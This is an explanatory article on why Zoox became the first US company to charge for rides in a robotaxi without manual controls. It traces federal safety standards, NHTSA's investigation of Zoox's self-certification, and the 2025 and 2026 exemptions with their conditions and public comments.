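# Why Zoox was the first US company to charge for rides in a car without manual controls, ahead of Waymo and Tesla

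## What US law requires of a car that no human can drive

A robotaxi carries passengers on request with no human driver. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs adapted cars, which have an ADS but keep a steering wheel and pedals. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and the carmaker Tesla have also produced purpose-built vehicles, the Zoox robotaxi and the Tesla Cybercab, which have no manual controls, so nobody inside can drive them.

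In August 2026 Zoox became the first US company to charge for rides in a car of that kind. The main dates are these:

- **October 2020:** Waymo opens rides without a human driver to the paying public in the Phoenix area.
- **30 July 2026:** The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets and enforces vehicle safety standards, announces an exemption that lets Zoox deploy its robotaxi commercially. It takes effect on 31 July.
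- **10 August 2026:** The day Zoox set for its first fares, in Las Vegas.
- **3 September 2026:** Tesla opens its Cybercab service in Austin, Texas, without having asked for an exemption.

Waymo had been selling driverless rides in cars with manual controls for almost six years when Zoox became the first US company to charge for rides in a car without them. Separate rules cover driverless operation, manual controls and fares. State law mostly determines whether a car may use public roads with nobody driving it. Federal vehicle standards determine whether a manufacturer may build it without a brake pedal. Fares are also mainly a state matter, although NHTSA can ban them as a condition of an exemption from the federal standards, as it did for Zoox in 2025.

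Press reports often treat these questions as one. InsideEVs, for example, made the partly correct claim that federal regulations require all robotaxis, including Waymo's, to keep traditional controls.

### How a car gets certified

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), more than 60 numbered rules on matters such as brakes, lamps and crash protection. The U.S. Code forbids anyone to manufacture for sale, sell or introduce into interstate commerce a new vehicle unless it meets every applicable standard and has a certificate saying so. Because the ban covers introducing a vehicle into interstate commerce, a robotaxi company that keeps its cars and sells only rides still has to comply.

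The manufacturer issues the certificate itself. In Europe a public authority must approve a new model before anyone can sell it, but US law requires no such approval. Once the manufacturer is satisfied that the car complies, it attaches a permanent label and can start deliveries. However, the U.S. Code bars a manufacturer from issuing the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect.

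NHTSA (2020) explained in a notice on test procedures that a manufacturer may rely on simulations or engineering analysis instead of running the agency's own tests, as long as it takes reasonable care to establish that the car would pass them.

NHTSA checks cars after they are certified, typically by buying and testing new ones that carry the certification label. It can also ask a manufacturer for the data behind a certificate, investigate safety defects and oversee recalls. In a June 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the agency counted unsafe behavior by an ADS among the defects it can pursue.

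NHTSA has to treat bad automated driving as a defect because no federal motor vehicle safety standard covers how well a car drives itself. The law firm Sidley noted in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the agency had yet to propose performance standards for automated driving systems. A car can therefore meet every standard with mediocre driving software if its equipment is conventional, but can fail because it lacks a pedal even if its software is excellent.

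### The brake pedal, and the steering wheel

FMVSS No. 135 covers the brakes of cars and other light vehicles. Much of it concerns performance, such as how far a car travels before it stops, and a computer can work the brakes in such a test as well as a foot can. But the standard also prescribes equipment. The government's online edition of its regulations, the eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, still contained this sentence on 10 August 2026, in paragraph S5.3.1: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." (Service brakes are the ones that slow a moving car. The parking brake needs a separate hand or foot control.)

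An adapted car meets S5.3.1 because it was built with a brake pedal and still has it, even though the ADS applies the brakes electronically. The rule does not require anyone to sit behind the pedal.

S5.3.1 requires the brakes to have a foot control, which is an obstacle for a car without pedals. In November 2015, Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, described to NHTSA a car without a steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. It proposed that the agency either regard the software as the "driver" or treat rules about drivers as irrelevant to such a car. NHTSA (2016) accepted that the software was the driver, since no occupant could be, but held that it could not interpret away the plain language of S5.3.1. Google would have to wait for an amendment to the standard or petition for an exemption.

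In the 2016 letter, NHTSA also told Google that a manufacturer could not certify a car unless the agency had some way to verify compliance. The official test for FMVSS No. 126, on electronic stability control, uses a machine to turn the steering wheel through a precise maneuver, so under the 2016 view a car without a steering wheel could not be validly certified. NHTSA withdrew this part of the letter in December 2020, saying it had misread the Safety Act. A manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care may now certify a car that the agency cannot test by its own procedure.

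That answers the objection that NHTSA cannot run its tests on a car without pedals, but it does not seem to resolve the problem of S5.3.1 in the brake standard, which requires a part rather than a test. A footnote in the 2020 notice cites the brake pedal as an example of equipment that a standard specifically requires. A manufacturer that certifies a car without pedals therefore needs an argument about the wording of the brake standard as well as evidence that the car stops in time.

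In the 2016 letter, NHTSA agreed with Google that no Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) expressly requires a steering wheel. *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (Cannon, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed to the trade journal CCJ that none requires an accelerator pedal either.

Leaving out the steering wheel conflicts with federal standards indirectly, through rules on other equipment. FMVSS No. 108, the lighting standard, requires a turn signal that cancels itself when the steering wheel rotates and that a person can also cancel by hand. It also requires a headlamp switch within easy reach of the driver's hand or foot. The conflicts extend well beyond the controls, and Zoox asked for an exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on windshield wipers and rear visibility (Federal Register, 2026).

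NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to drop the pedal requirement for cars that no human can drive. The law firm Sidley advised manufacturers that the existing rule applies until a final rule takes effect.

### What the 2022 rule changed

In March 2022 NHTSA announced its first occupant protection standards for vehicles without driving controls. The rule covered only occupant protection and did not give companies general permission to build such vehicles.

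NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) amended only the 200-series standards, which cover protecting occupants in a crash. Those standards had used terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel" to specify where test dummies and air bags go. Under the amended text, a left front seat without controls counts as a passenger seat and must meet the crash requirements for the right front seat wherever possible. Many of the standards no longer apply to vehicles that carry only goods, because these have no occupants to protect. The agency estimated that manufacturers would save about $995 per vehicle by no longer having to install steering controls.

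Some safety groups thought even this went too far. The Center for Auto Safety wanted manual controls to stay until someone had proved that automated vehicles were at least equally safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, complained that the rule opened a way to sell automated vehicles before any regulation governed how an ADS should behave. NHTSA replied that a conventionally configured car with an ADS could already be sold if it met the standards.

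The agency added that the manufacturer of a car without controls might still need an exemption, because the rule did not change the brake standard or the other non-crash standards. The rule also covered only forward-facing front seats, so it did not apply to a cabin like Zoox's, which has two benches facing each other.

### Ways to put such a car on the road

One option is to self-certify anyway. The manufacturer avoids an application, a wait and a limit on the number of cars, but risks NHTSA later finding the certificate unfounded. Zoox tried this before seeking exemptions. According to EVwire, Tesla is self-certifying the Cybercab, which Tesla says meets the existing standards.

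A manufacturer can instead ask for a demonstration exemption under section 30114 of the Safety Act. This section lets NHTSA, acting for the Secretary of Transportation, exempt a vehicle from the general ban for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show or display. It sets no safety test for applicants and no limit on the number of vehicles, leaving the terms to the agency.

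For years NHTSA used this power only for imported vehicles. Between 2016 and 2024 it exempted 347 imported vehicles with an automated driving system, for 295 projects in 31 states. In 2025 it extended the practice to vehicles built in the United States, and on 4 August 2025 it granted Zoox a demonstration exemption (NHTSA, 2025). A condition in the agency's letter, which does not appear in section 30114, barred Zoox from carrying people in exchange for "revenue-generating fares", so the company could give the public rides but could not charge for them.

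For a commercial service the relevant route is a Part 555 exemption, so named after the part of the federal regulations that sets out the procedure. The statutory test is in the U.S. Code's *General exemptions*, section 30113. NHTSA must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the Safety Act, and must also find that one of four grounds applies:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
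- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of nonexempt vehicles.

Zoox applied on the last of these grounds, and NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption on it. An applicant on this ground must provide a detailed analysis showing that the complete car is as safe as one that complies with the standards. It does not have to show, for example, that its brakes satisfy No. 135 in some equivalent way.

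Unless it is granted for hardship, the exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles for sale in the United States in any 12-month period and lasts at most two years. The manufacturer must apply again to renew it. A hardship exemption can last three years and has no 2,500-vehicle limit, but only manufacturers that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in their latest production year can apply, and they must submit a full financial statement. Zoox builds few enough vehicles to qualify, but with Amazon as its owner, it would presumably have struggled to show hardship.

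The exemption procedure is slow. NHTSA must publish the application, take public comments and give its reasons if it grants the request. Each exempt car must carry a permanent label identifying the standards it does not meet. An adapted car that meets the standards needs neither the exemption nor the label, and the 2,500 limit does not apply to it.

NHTSA gave Nuro a Part 555 exemption for an automated vehicle in February 2020, before Zoox obtained one. Nuro's exemption covered up to 2,500 vehicles a year, but those were small, slow delivery vehicles with no occupants.

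The ban also has an exception for testing, which lets some manufacturers run noncompliant prototypes on public roads without asking NHTSA for permission. Under the U.S. Code, the exception applies only to companies that had distributed certified vehicles in the United States before December 2015 and that agree not to sell the test vehicle afterwards. It appears to cover Tesla but not Zoox. Because it is limited to testing and evaluation, neither company could use it to run a commercial service.

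### What the states decide

A federal exemption makes the car itself lawful, but the state decides whether a company may run it without a driver in a given city and whether it may charge for rides. Zoox's 2025 exemption from NHTSA required the company to follow state and local law and to hold any permits needed for its routes. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless operation, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates paid passenger service.

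Where an FMVSS is in force, section 30103 of the Safety Act allows a state standard on the same aspect of performance only if it is identical to the federal one. California's rules for passenger carriers still include inspections of horns, windshield wipers and mirrors. In August 2025, Zoox asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to exempt its robotaxi from those checks because they cover parts the car does not have (Zoox, 2025). It argued that California law exempts autonomous vehicles from such equipment rules as long as they comply with federal regulations. On that argument, a car's state permits could depend on whether it complies with federal regulations.

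Waymo's cars comply with federal standards, so it has needed only the states' permission to charge. Zoox needed federal relief first, then the states' permission. Smart Cities Dive reported that after the July 2026 decision, Zoox was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides. *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the company would start charging fares in Las Vegas the following month but still lacked permits in California.

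## Zoox's disputed self-certification and its 2025 permit for free rides

On 30 June 2022, Zoox attached a label to its robotaxi stating that the car met every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS). The car had no brake pedal, mirrors or windshield wipers. NHTSA disputed the claim for three years, and in August 2025 Zoox accepted a permit that required it to remove the claim and carry passengers for free.

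### Why Zoox certified the car itself

Other companies with similar vehicles had asked for exemptions. Nuro had one for its delivery vehicle, and Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, applied in 2022 for its Origin, which also had seats that faced each other. Zoox's co-founder and chief technology officer, Jesse Levinson, told Reuters that a car needing no exemption let the company "control our own destiny" and deploy at scale (Lee, 2022). An exemption would usually limit the number of cars, and Levinson said Zoox's California factory could build tens of thousands. He acknowledged that self-certification was a higher standard and made Zoox liable for the car's safety.

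Zoox knew that NHTSA disagreed with it about the pedal, and it challenged the agency openly. It objected to NHTSA's reading of the rules in a public comment in January 2021, and in spring 2022 it told the agency that it was about to certify the car and invited officials to visit.

### The argument over what the standards require

NHTSA responded on 6 September 2022 with a special order, a list of questions that a company must answer under oath. The *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* contained 20 requests, and Zoox faced civil penalties of up to $24,423 a day if it failed to answer fully or truthfully.

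Many of NHTSA's questions were about how the text of a rule applied to the car's design. Federal regulations define a driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control system, so NHTSA asked whether the car had a driver. It also asked which end Zoox had treated as the front, since the car travels in both directions and many standards depend on the answer. Standard No. 104 requires each vehicle to have a power-driven wiping system. Zoox, which had classified the vehicle as a passenger car for certification, had written on Twitter that visibility in the rain was not a problem for it because "Zoox isn't a car".

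Zoox (2022) replied on 7 November. It based its legal case on the Safety Act, which defines a safety standard as a minimum standard of *performance* and requires it to meet a need for safety. So where a standard could be read as requiring a particular part, Zoox asked what the part was for, why NHTSA had specified it, and whether that purpose still applied to a car that no human drives. By this reasoning, a car does not need wipers if its sensors do not rely on a view through the windshield.

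Zoox also relied on precedent. In 1999, NHTSA considered a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted automatically, which the literal wording of Standard No. 102 did not allow. The agency decided that the rule restricted only a driver's use of the starter and said it would update the wording later. In a 2016 letter about a BMW design, it accepted that the car itself could apply a brake that Standard No. 114 required "to be depressed".

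The rest of Zoox's case was about testing. Zoox said it had used NHTSA's published procedures unchanged for 20 standards and with minor adjustments for four. For another three, it had written its own procedures for applying the controls and left the rest of the test unchanged. It hired many of the test houses that NHTSA uses. NHTSA blacked out much of the detail on individual standards when it released the reply, so the public can see the general argument but not how it applies to every standard.

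The BMW letter is probably Zoox's best precedent, because it does not tie braking to a human foot. But it does not remove the requirement in S5.3.1, the paragraph of the brake standard that explicitly calls for a foot control. The earlier interpretations also came from NHTSA itself, whereas Zoox adopted its own after the agency had told Google in 2016 that NHTSA could not remove the foot control requirement through interpretation.

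Zoox had a better argument about consistency. NHTSA had already accepted that a car without a human driver needs neither a driver's seat nor some of the manual controls. Zoox later argued that this made the remaining requirements ambiguous, which NHTSA could resolve by issuing an interpretation. NHTSA maintained that certain hand and foot controls, and visibility aids such as mirrors and wipers, were still required in cars that no human drives, and that Zoox could omit them only with an exemption.

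### What investigation AQ23001 found

While NHTSA was still reviewing Zoox's self-certification, the company used it to obtain a California permit and began driving on public roads, according to InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut*.

On 3 March 2023, NHTSA opened audit query AQ23001, an inquiry into how Zoox had met its legal duty to have a sound basis for its certificate. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023) raised particular concerns about how far Zoox had relied on test procedures it had devised alone and on its own decisions that certain standards did not apply to such an unusual car.

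In 2024, three NHTSA employees inspected two vehicles at a Zoox facility in Las Vegas, and the agency sent Zoox a report that December. NHTSA did not publish the findings, but the Washington Post obtained a copy through a public records request to California officials. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), a reprint of the Post's story, the inspectors recorded "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. The cars lacked brake pedals, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers and defoggers, and their windshields were not made of the required type of glass.

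Zoox's argument from purpose works reasonably well for the missing equipment, which exists to help a human drive, but not for the glass, because the wrong type could endanger passengers in a crash whoever is driving. Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, called the glass "a big screwup". In its statement to the Post, Zoox stood by its certification and defended the absence of mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a pedal, but did not mention the glass.

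Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, cautioned that the findings did not necessarily make the car unsafe and had no bearing on how well it drove in traffic. Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the company's strategy as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later".

The report also put Zoox's state permits at risk and could have led to a recall. California requires autonomous vehicles to comply with the federal standards, and Wansley could not see how the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could let testing continue unless NHTSA exempted the car. The department replied that the federal review was still under way. Nevada's motor vehicle department said it had taken no action.

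On 19 December 2024, Zoox was still telling California's Public Utilities Commission that the robotaxi was certified to all applicable federal standards, and the commission renewed Zoox's permits two days later. In August 2025, after NHTSA had granted the exemption, Zoox sent the commission an updated request to reflect what it called a change in its certification status (Zoox, 2025).

### How a program for imports opened to Zoox

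In early 2025, the only exemption open to Zoox for a robotaxi service was the commercial one under Part 555, which NHTSA had never granted to an automated passenger vehicle. The agency's Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, which handled the simpler demonstration exemptions, was still limited to imports, so Zoox could not apply for its California-built cars.

NHTSA had limited the program to imported vehicles because the wording of its legal basis, section 30114 of the Safety Act, originally arose in connection with imports. But the section does not mention where a vehicle was built. In a letter of 24 April 2025, NHTSA (2025) announced that it would also accept requests for US-built vehicles, provided the purpose was non-commercial research or demonstration.

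NHTSA did this without first writing new regulations. It reasoned that Congress had given it the power directly, so it could decide applications one at a time while it worked on permanent procedures. Otherwise, Zoox would have had to wait for those procedures or use Part 555.

Zoox applied for an exemption on 5 June, six weeks after the April letter. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company still maintained that it had certified the car in good faith "under a reasonable and logical reading of the FMVSS". It acknowledged that NHTSA read the standards differently, and said it was applying "to resolve this matter" after recent conversations with the agency. Zoox said it would keep operating its existing cars while NHTSA considered the request, and that it expected an exemption to settle the concerns behind AQ23001.

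Zoox also promised not to take revenue directly from fares through its app. In a footnote, it cited a 1995 NHTSA letter to argue that section 30114 does not expressly prohibit commercial activity, but it did not ask for permission to charge.

### What the permit allowed and forbade

NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption on 4 August 2025, 60 days after Zoox applied. The exemption let Zoox carry members of the public in Foster City and San Francisco, California, and in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Zoox had told NHTSA that it eventually wanted to operate in Austin and Miami too, but the exemption did not cover those cities.

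The letter from NHTSA (2025) contained 28 conditions. These shaped the service most:

- Zoox could not charge fares. The ban also covered delivery fees hidden in a subscription or in the price of goods.
- Only the individual cars listed in the application could run. No more than 50 could operate at once until Zoox had reported on a full month of driving and met NHTSA to discuss it.
- The cars had to stay on approved roads, with speed limits of at most 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in Clark County.
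- They could not operate in heavy rain, snow, heavy fog or sustained winds above 25 mph.
- A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times, ready to make any car stop or pull over.
- Children under eight could not ride, and older children needed an adult with them.

Under the permit, Zoox had to notify NHTSA of any crash or injury within one business day. Each month it also had to report the mileage of every car and events such as sudden braking, lost connections and unplanned disengagements of the automated driving system. If it wanted to change the route, the operating conditions or the car's capabilities, it needed permission first and had to allow at least 45 days for an answer. The permit ran until 4 August 2026, and NHTSA could modify, suspend or revoke it before then.

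Zoox also had to tell passengers before they boarded that they were entering a demonstration vehicle with an exemption from federal standards. It had to cover or remove every statement that the cars complied with all those standards.

NHTSA closed its investigation, AQ23001, on the same day. The exemption applied to all 64 vehicles then under investigation except some 2023 models, which Zoox had withdrawn from public roads. In its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its cars instead of seeking an exemption. The agency cited the exemption as its reason for closing the case, and recorded no penalty and no final ruling on whether the 2022 certificate had been lawful. Zoox said it was excited to "put these discussions behind us", The American Bazaar reported.

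The settlement therefore left the central legal question undecided. The question has since come up again with Tesla, which self-certified the Cybercab and faces its own NHTSA investigation, according to Stan (2026).

### How far the dispute delayed Zoox

Zoox received the demonstration permit more than three years after self-certifying its cars, but the cars were on the road for part of that time despite the dispute. By March 2025, Zoox had a small pilot fleet in California and Nevada and said it had completed thousands of trips with employees and guests. It was also preparing to open a public service in Las Vegas that year.

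It is also unclear whether Zoox would have won a commercial exemption much sooner if it had applied in 2022. Cruise applied that year, and by March 2025 NHTSA had still not granted one for any automated passenger vehicle. In June 2025, NHTSA (2025) admitted that its Part 555 process was poorly suited to automated vehicles and had led to long delays, and it promised to decide most applications "within months rather than years".

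Zoox filed its commercial application on 22 August 2025, and NHTSA took just over eleven months to announce a decision. Zoox might have saved much of that time if it had filed a complete application before the agency changed its procedures. The dispute probably delayed Zoox by less than a year, assuming that NHTSA would not have approved such a car before 2025 anyway.

More importantly, Zoox lost the freedom that Levinson had wanted. If the 2022 certificate had stood, no federal rule would have stopped the company from charging fares or limited the size of its fleet. Claims Journal reported that in June 2025 Zoox opened a factory where it planned to eventually build 10,000 robotaxis a year. But the commercial exemption it then requested covered at most 2,500 a year.

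### How far it prepared the commercial petition

Zoox submitted its commercial petition 18 days after receiving the demonstration exemption. Spokesperson Whitney Jencks said the company would begin with the demonstration exemption and follow it with the commercial one, according to *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*.

The inspection had already revealed problems under five of the eight standards from which Zoox's petition sought relief: the missing brake pedal, mirrors, wipers and defoggers, and the incorrect glass. The other three standards concern lighting, interior impacts and crash protection. Zoox also abandoned its 2022 position on the brakes. According to NHTSA's summary of the petition in the Federal Register, the missing pedal was now one of the features that prevented Zoox from certifying the car.

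The tests Zoox ran for its self-certification probably also helped its petition, since the basis on which it applied required it to show that the whole car was as safe as a compliant one. Under the demonstration permit, NHTSA also received a monthly record of the same model carrying the public while it was considering the petition.

The permit also gave Zoox and NHTSA experience with a form of supervision that the agency wanted to use for commercial fleets. In its June 2025 letter, NHTSA proposed to oversee these fleets through letters it could update as the technology developed, much as it did under the demonstration program. The July 2026 grant provides for such documents, called Operational Authorizations. The grant took effect on 31 July, four days before the demonstration permit expired.

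## How NHTSA decided the July 2026 exemption

To decide Zoox's petition for a commercial exemption, NHTSA had to compare the robotaxi with a car that meets every federal standard. This comparison is fairly simple for equipment such as pedals and wipers but much less useful for judging how well the software drives, so NHTSA addressed the driving mainly by setting conditions on the fleet.

### From petition to decision

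In its petition of 22 August 2025, Zoox asked for the longest exemption and the largest fleet that the law allows on the legal basis it chose. It supported its safety case with nine appendices, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026).

On 25 September 2025, NHTSA published a notice that it had received the petition. It did not yet ask for comments because it might need more information from Zoox first (NHTSA, 2025). It then questioned Zoox about the vehicle's design, the automated driving system (ADS) and how the company ran its fleet. The public file includes Zoox's answers, dated 15 January 2026, and documents from later that month, such as an owner's manual, an air bag label, an emergency response guide and training material for first responders.

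In March 2026 NHTSA asked the public whether it should grant the petition and, if so, on what terms. The 30-day comment period closed on 10 April, and the agency received 120 comments. NHTSA posted only redacted versions of Zoox's petition, appendices and answers, because the company had requested confidentiality for parts of them.

NHTSA had the petition for 201 days before it opened the comment period, and announced its decision 111 days after the period closed. Most of the time therefore went to the first stage, when the agency gathers information from the applicant. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) acknowledged that extensive follow-up questions had often lengthened the agency's reviews of automated vehicles. NHTSA published guidance on what applicants should submit to avoid such delays, but released it with the Zoox decision, too late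 to help Zoox.

### The legal test, with the brakes as an example

The legal test refers to "selling" a car that is at least as safe overall as a compliant one, but Zoox does not intend to sell any cars. NHTSA (2026) resolved this by describing the test as covering a company that wants to sell a vehicle or otherwise deploy it commercially. That seems reasonable, since the ban on noncompliant vehicles also applies to companies that only sell rides.

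The brakes show how the exemption test works. FMVSS No. 135 requires a foot control for the brakes and limits stopping distance. In its basic test with cold brakes, for example, a car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 meters. A Zoox robotaxi has no pedal, so it fails the standard however quickly its computer stops it.

The exemption test is based on how much safety the car loses by not having a brake pedal. The loss would be enormous in a car with a human driver, but nobody in a Zoox robotaxi has the job of braking. A pedal could still help if the software failed, but only if a passenger noticed in time and could reach it. Even in a robotaxi with full manual controls, a passenger in the back could not reach the pedal.

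The missing pedal therefore reduces safety only slightly, as long as the car's own system brakes at least as well as a compliant car. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

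NHTSA also had to consider the other seven standards and then judge the car as a whole. In principle, a car that is slightly worse in one respect can still pass if it is better in another.

Zoox had to justify the complete car, but some accounts of the case describe a test that concerns the safety of a single feature. MEMA (2026), a trade association for vehicle suppliers, cited the ground for companies that are developing or field-testing a new safety feature. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* also described the exemption as one for new safety technology.

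NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* still asks companies in Zoox's position to explain, for each standard the car does not meet, how the car is equally safe without meeting it.

### The eight standards

The exemption covers only parts of eight standards, and Zoox must still comply with the rest of each one. The table combines the list of standards in the grant with Motor1's description of the requirements NHTSA waived. The last column gives each requirement's purpose in an ordinary car, which largely determines how much it matters that the Zoox robotaxi does not meet it.

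| Standard | What it requires | How the Zoox robotaxi differs | Purpose in an ordinary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 103, defrosting and defogging | A system that clears frost and mist from the windshield | It has no such system | Keeps the driver's view clear |
| No. 104, wiping and washing | Powered wipers and a washer | It has no wipers | Keeps the driver's view clear in rain |
| No. 108, lamps | A turn signal that cancels when the steering wheel turns, and a headlamp switch within the driver's reach | It has no steering wheel and no driver's switches | Lets the driver work the lamps |
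| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a rear camera image for the driver | It has no mirrors and no driver to look at an image | Shows the driver what is behind the car |
| No. 135, brakes | A foot control | It has no pedal | Lets the driver stop the car |
| No. 201, interior impact | Padded sun visors at the front seats | It has no sun visors | Shades the eyes, with padding to soften a blow to the head |
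| No. 205, glass | Limits on scratching and distortion in the windshield | Its glass does not meet these limits | Gives the driver a clear view through the windshield |
| No. 208, crash protection | An air bag warning label on the sun visor | It has no visor to carry the label | Warns people about the danger of air bags, especially to children |

Six of these requirements exist to help a human see or control the car. The other two protect passengers, but neither gap looks serious. Sun visors are padded in case someone's head hits them, which can't happen in a car without visors. The air bag warning still matters, but Zoox can put it somewhere else, which is presumably the purpose of the label it filed in January 2026.

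The exemption is less alarming than the titles of the standards make it sound. If Motor1's description is complete, Zoox's exemption from part of the standard on "occupant crash protection" concerns only where a label goes, and the company must still meet the standard's crash test requirements.

The windshield also looks less worrying than it did when the inspectors' findings became public in 2025. The limits Motor1 lists, on abrasion and distortion, concern how well a person can see through the glass rather than how it breaks. Those limits are unnecessary in a car whose passengers do not need to watch the road.

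The car's sensors perform most of the functions of the missing equipment. MEMA cited the description in Zoox's petition of how the car relies on sensors instead of a driver's direct view. This is a good reason not to require mirrors, but it only partly justifies leaving out wipers and defrosters. Rain, mist and frost can also interfere with sensors, and the federal standards do not require a car to keep its sensors clear. NHTSA addressed some of this risk by prohibiting the cars from operating in adverse weather as a condition of the exemption.

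### How well the car drives

No federal standard covers how well a car's software drives, so comparing the Zoox robotaxi with a compliant car cannot show whether Zoox's software is good enough. Waymo can put its compliant cars on the road without first proving to NHTSA that its software meets any particular standard. If NHTSA had required better driving from Zoox before approving the exemption, it would have held Zoox to a standard its main competitor does not face, only because the Zoox robotaxi has no mirrors or pedals.

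This limits what NHTSA can demand when it decides a petition. The agency can still give some consideration to the software, because it must find that an exemption is in the public interest and can attach terms to it. Morrison made the same distinction to Reuters, praising the car's equipment but adding that the agency still wanted to make sure the ADS would operate appropriately.

NHTSA's new guidance requests details of what the sensors can perceive, how the automated driving system handles emergencies and failures, and how much testing it has had, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But the agency has no minimum standard for judging the answers.

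The equipment comparison can miss problems like one that occurred six weeks before the decision. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had not been closed off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

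On 8 July, Morrison told ADS developers in an open letter to focus immediately on stopping their cars from interfering with police and other first responders. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles for a software update, because they might not detect heavy smoke. NHTSA approved the exemption later that month.

The missing pedals and mirrors did not cause the problem, so the approval is less inconsistent than it might seem. A car with full manual controls and the same software could have driven into the same smoke, and a recall was the normal remedy for either car. But the case shows that a robotaxi can be legally equal to a compliant car while its software has a fault that matters in an emergency.

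Outsiders cannot easily judge the driving from federal crash data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has complained that most companies do not disclose how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates (Fortune, 2026). Companies also lack a clear standard for which incidents they must report, so they report many minor ones that a human driver would not.

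NHTSA knew more about Zoox than the public did, because it received the company's monthly reports under the demonstration permit. But while a fleet of about 100 cars may reveal common faults fairly quickly, it would take far more driving to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

NHTSA began work on performance standards for ADSs on 10 March 2026. The Safety Act requires such standards to be practicable and objective, and to meet a need for safety. The agency has announced a three-year, $5 million project with a branch of the engineering body SAE to gather data for them. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. Zoox's exemption expires on 31 July 2028, so its first term could end before any of them is in place.

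Zoox's own reports are supposed to help NHTSA write those standards. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* says this was the agency's stated purpose for the reporting conditions. This is reasonable, because a realistic driving standard is difficult to write without evidence from cars in service. But it also exposes passengers and other road users to the cars before the agency has decided how well the cars must drive.

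### What supporters and opponents told NHTSA

Several supporters emphasized mobility. The American Council of the Blind, a membership organization whose campaigns include removing barriers to transportation, wrote *Support for Zoox's petition* (2026). The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) argued that automated vehicles help older people, people with disabilities and others who cannot drive, and expected them to prevent crashes caused by human error.

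These are real benefits of robotaxis, but most of them do not depend on removing the steering wheel. A blind passenger can also travel alone in a Waymo, which has a steering wheel. The benefits support the exemption mainly because the exemption would put more robotaxis on the road and give passengers another company to choose from. NHTSA had to find that the exemption was in the public interest, and mobility is relevant to that finding, but it is not evidence that the Zoox robotaxi is as safe as a compliant car.

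The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, argued that the exemption would speed up the deployment of automated vehicles and help the United States keep its lead in the technology (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*). The group published its letter on 24 April, two weeks after the comment period closed, but NHTSA had promised to consider late comments where possible.

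MEMA, an association whose members make brakes, lights and other parts, gave more qualified support. It does not usually comment on individual exemptions, but it supported this kind as long as evidence showed that the vehicle was at least as safe. It argued that many standards specify hardware when they should specify a result, and pointed to NHTSA's work on camera systems, which can give a wider view than mirrors and reduce blind spots.

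MEMA also asked NHTSA to explain how it judges whether an unconventional car is equally safe, to use transparent and objective criteria, and to say how data from exempt vehicles would influence later rules. The interim guidance partly meets the first request because it describes the evidence applicants should provide. The reporting conditions relate to the third request, since NHTSA intends to use the data for its performance standards.

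The main transport unions wanted NHTSA to reject the petition. In *Zoox Petition for Exemption TTD Comments* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department, a federation that represents public transit workers, among others, objected to "governing by exemption". It argued that one approval would lead to many more petitions, and that the agency would then have created a de facto standard for automated vehicles without going through the normal rulemaking process.

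The federation supported this with NHTSA's own guidance, in which the agency says that an exemption is not a way to excuse a manufacturer whose preferred design conflicts with the standards. The agency also suggests there that a company with a radically different vehicle may do better to petition for a rule change.

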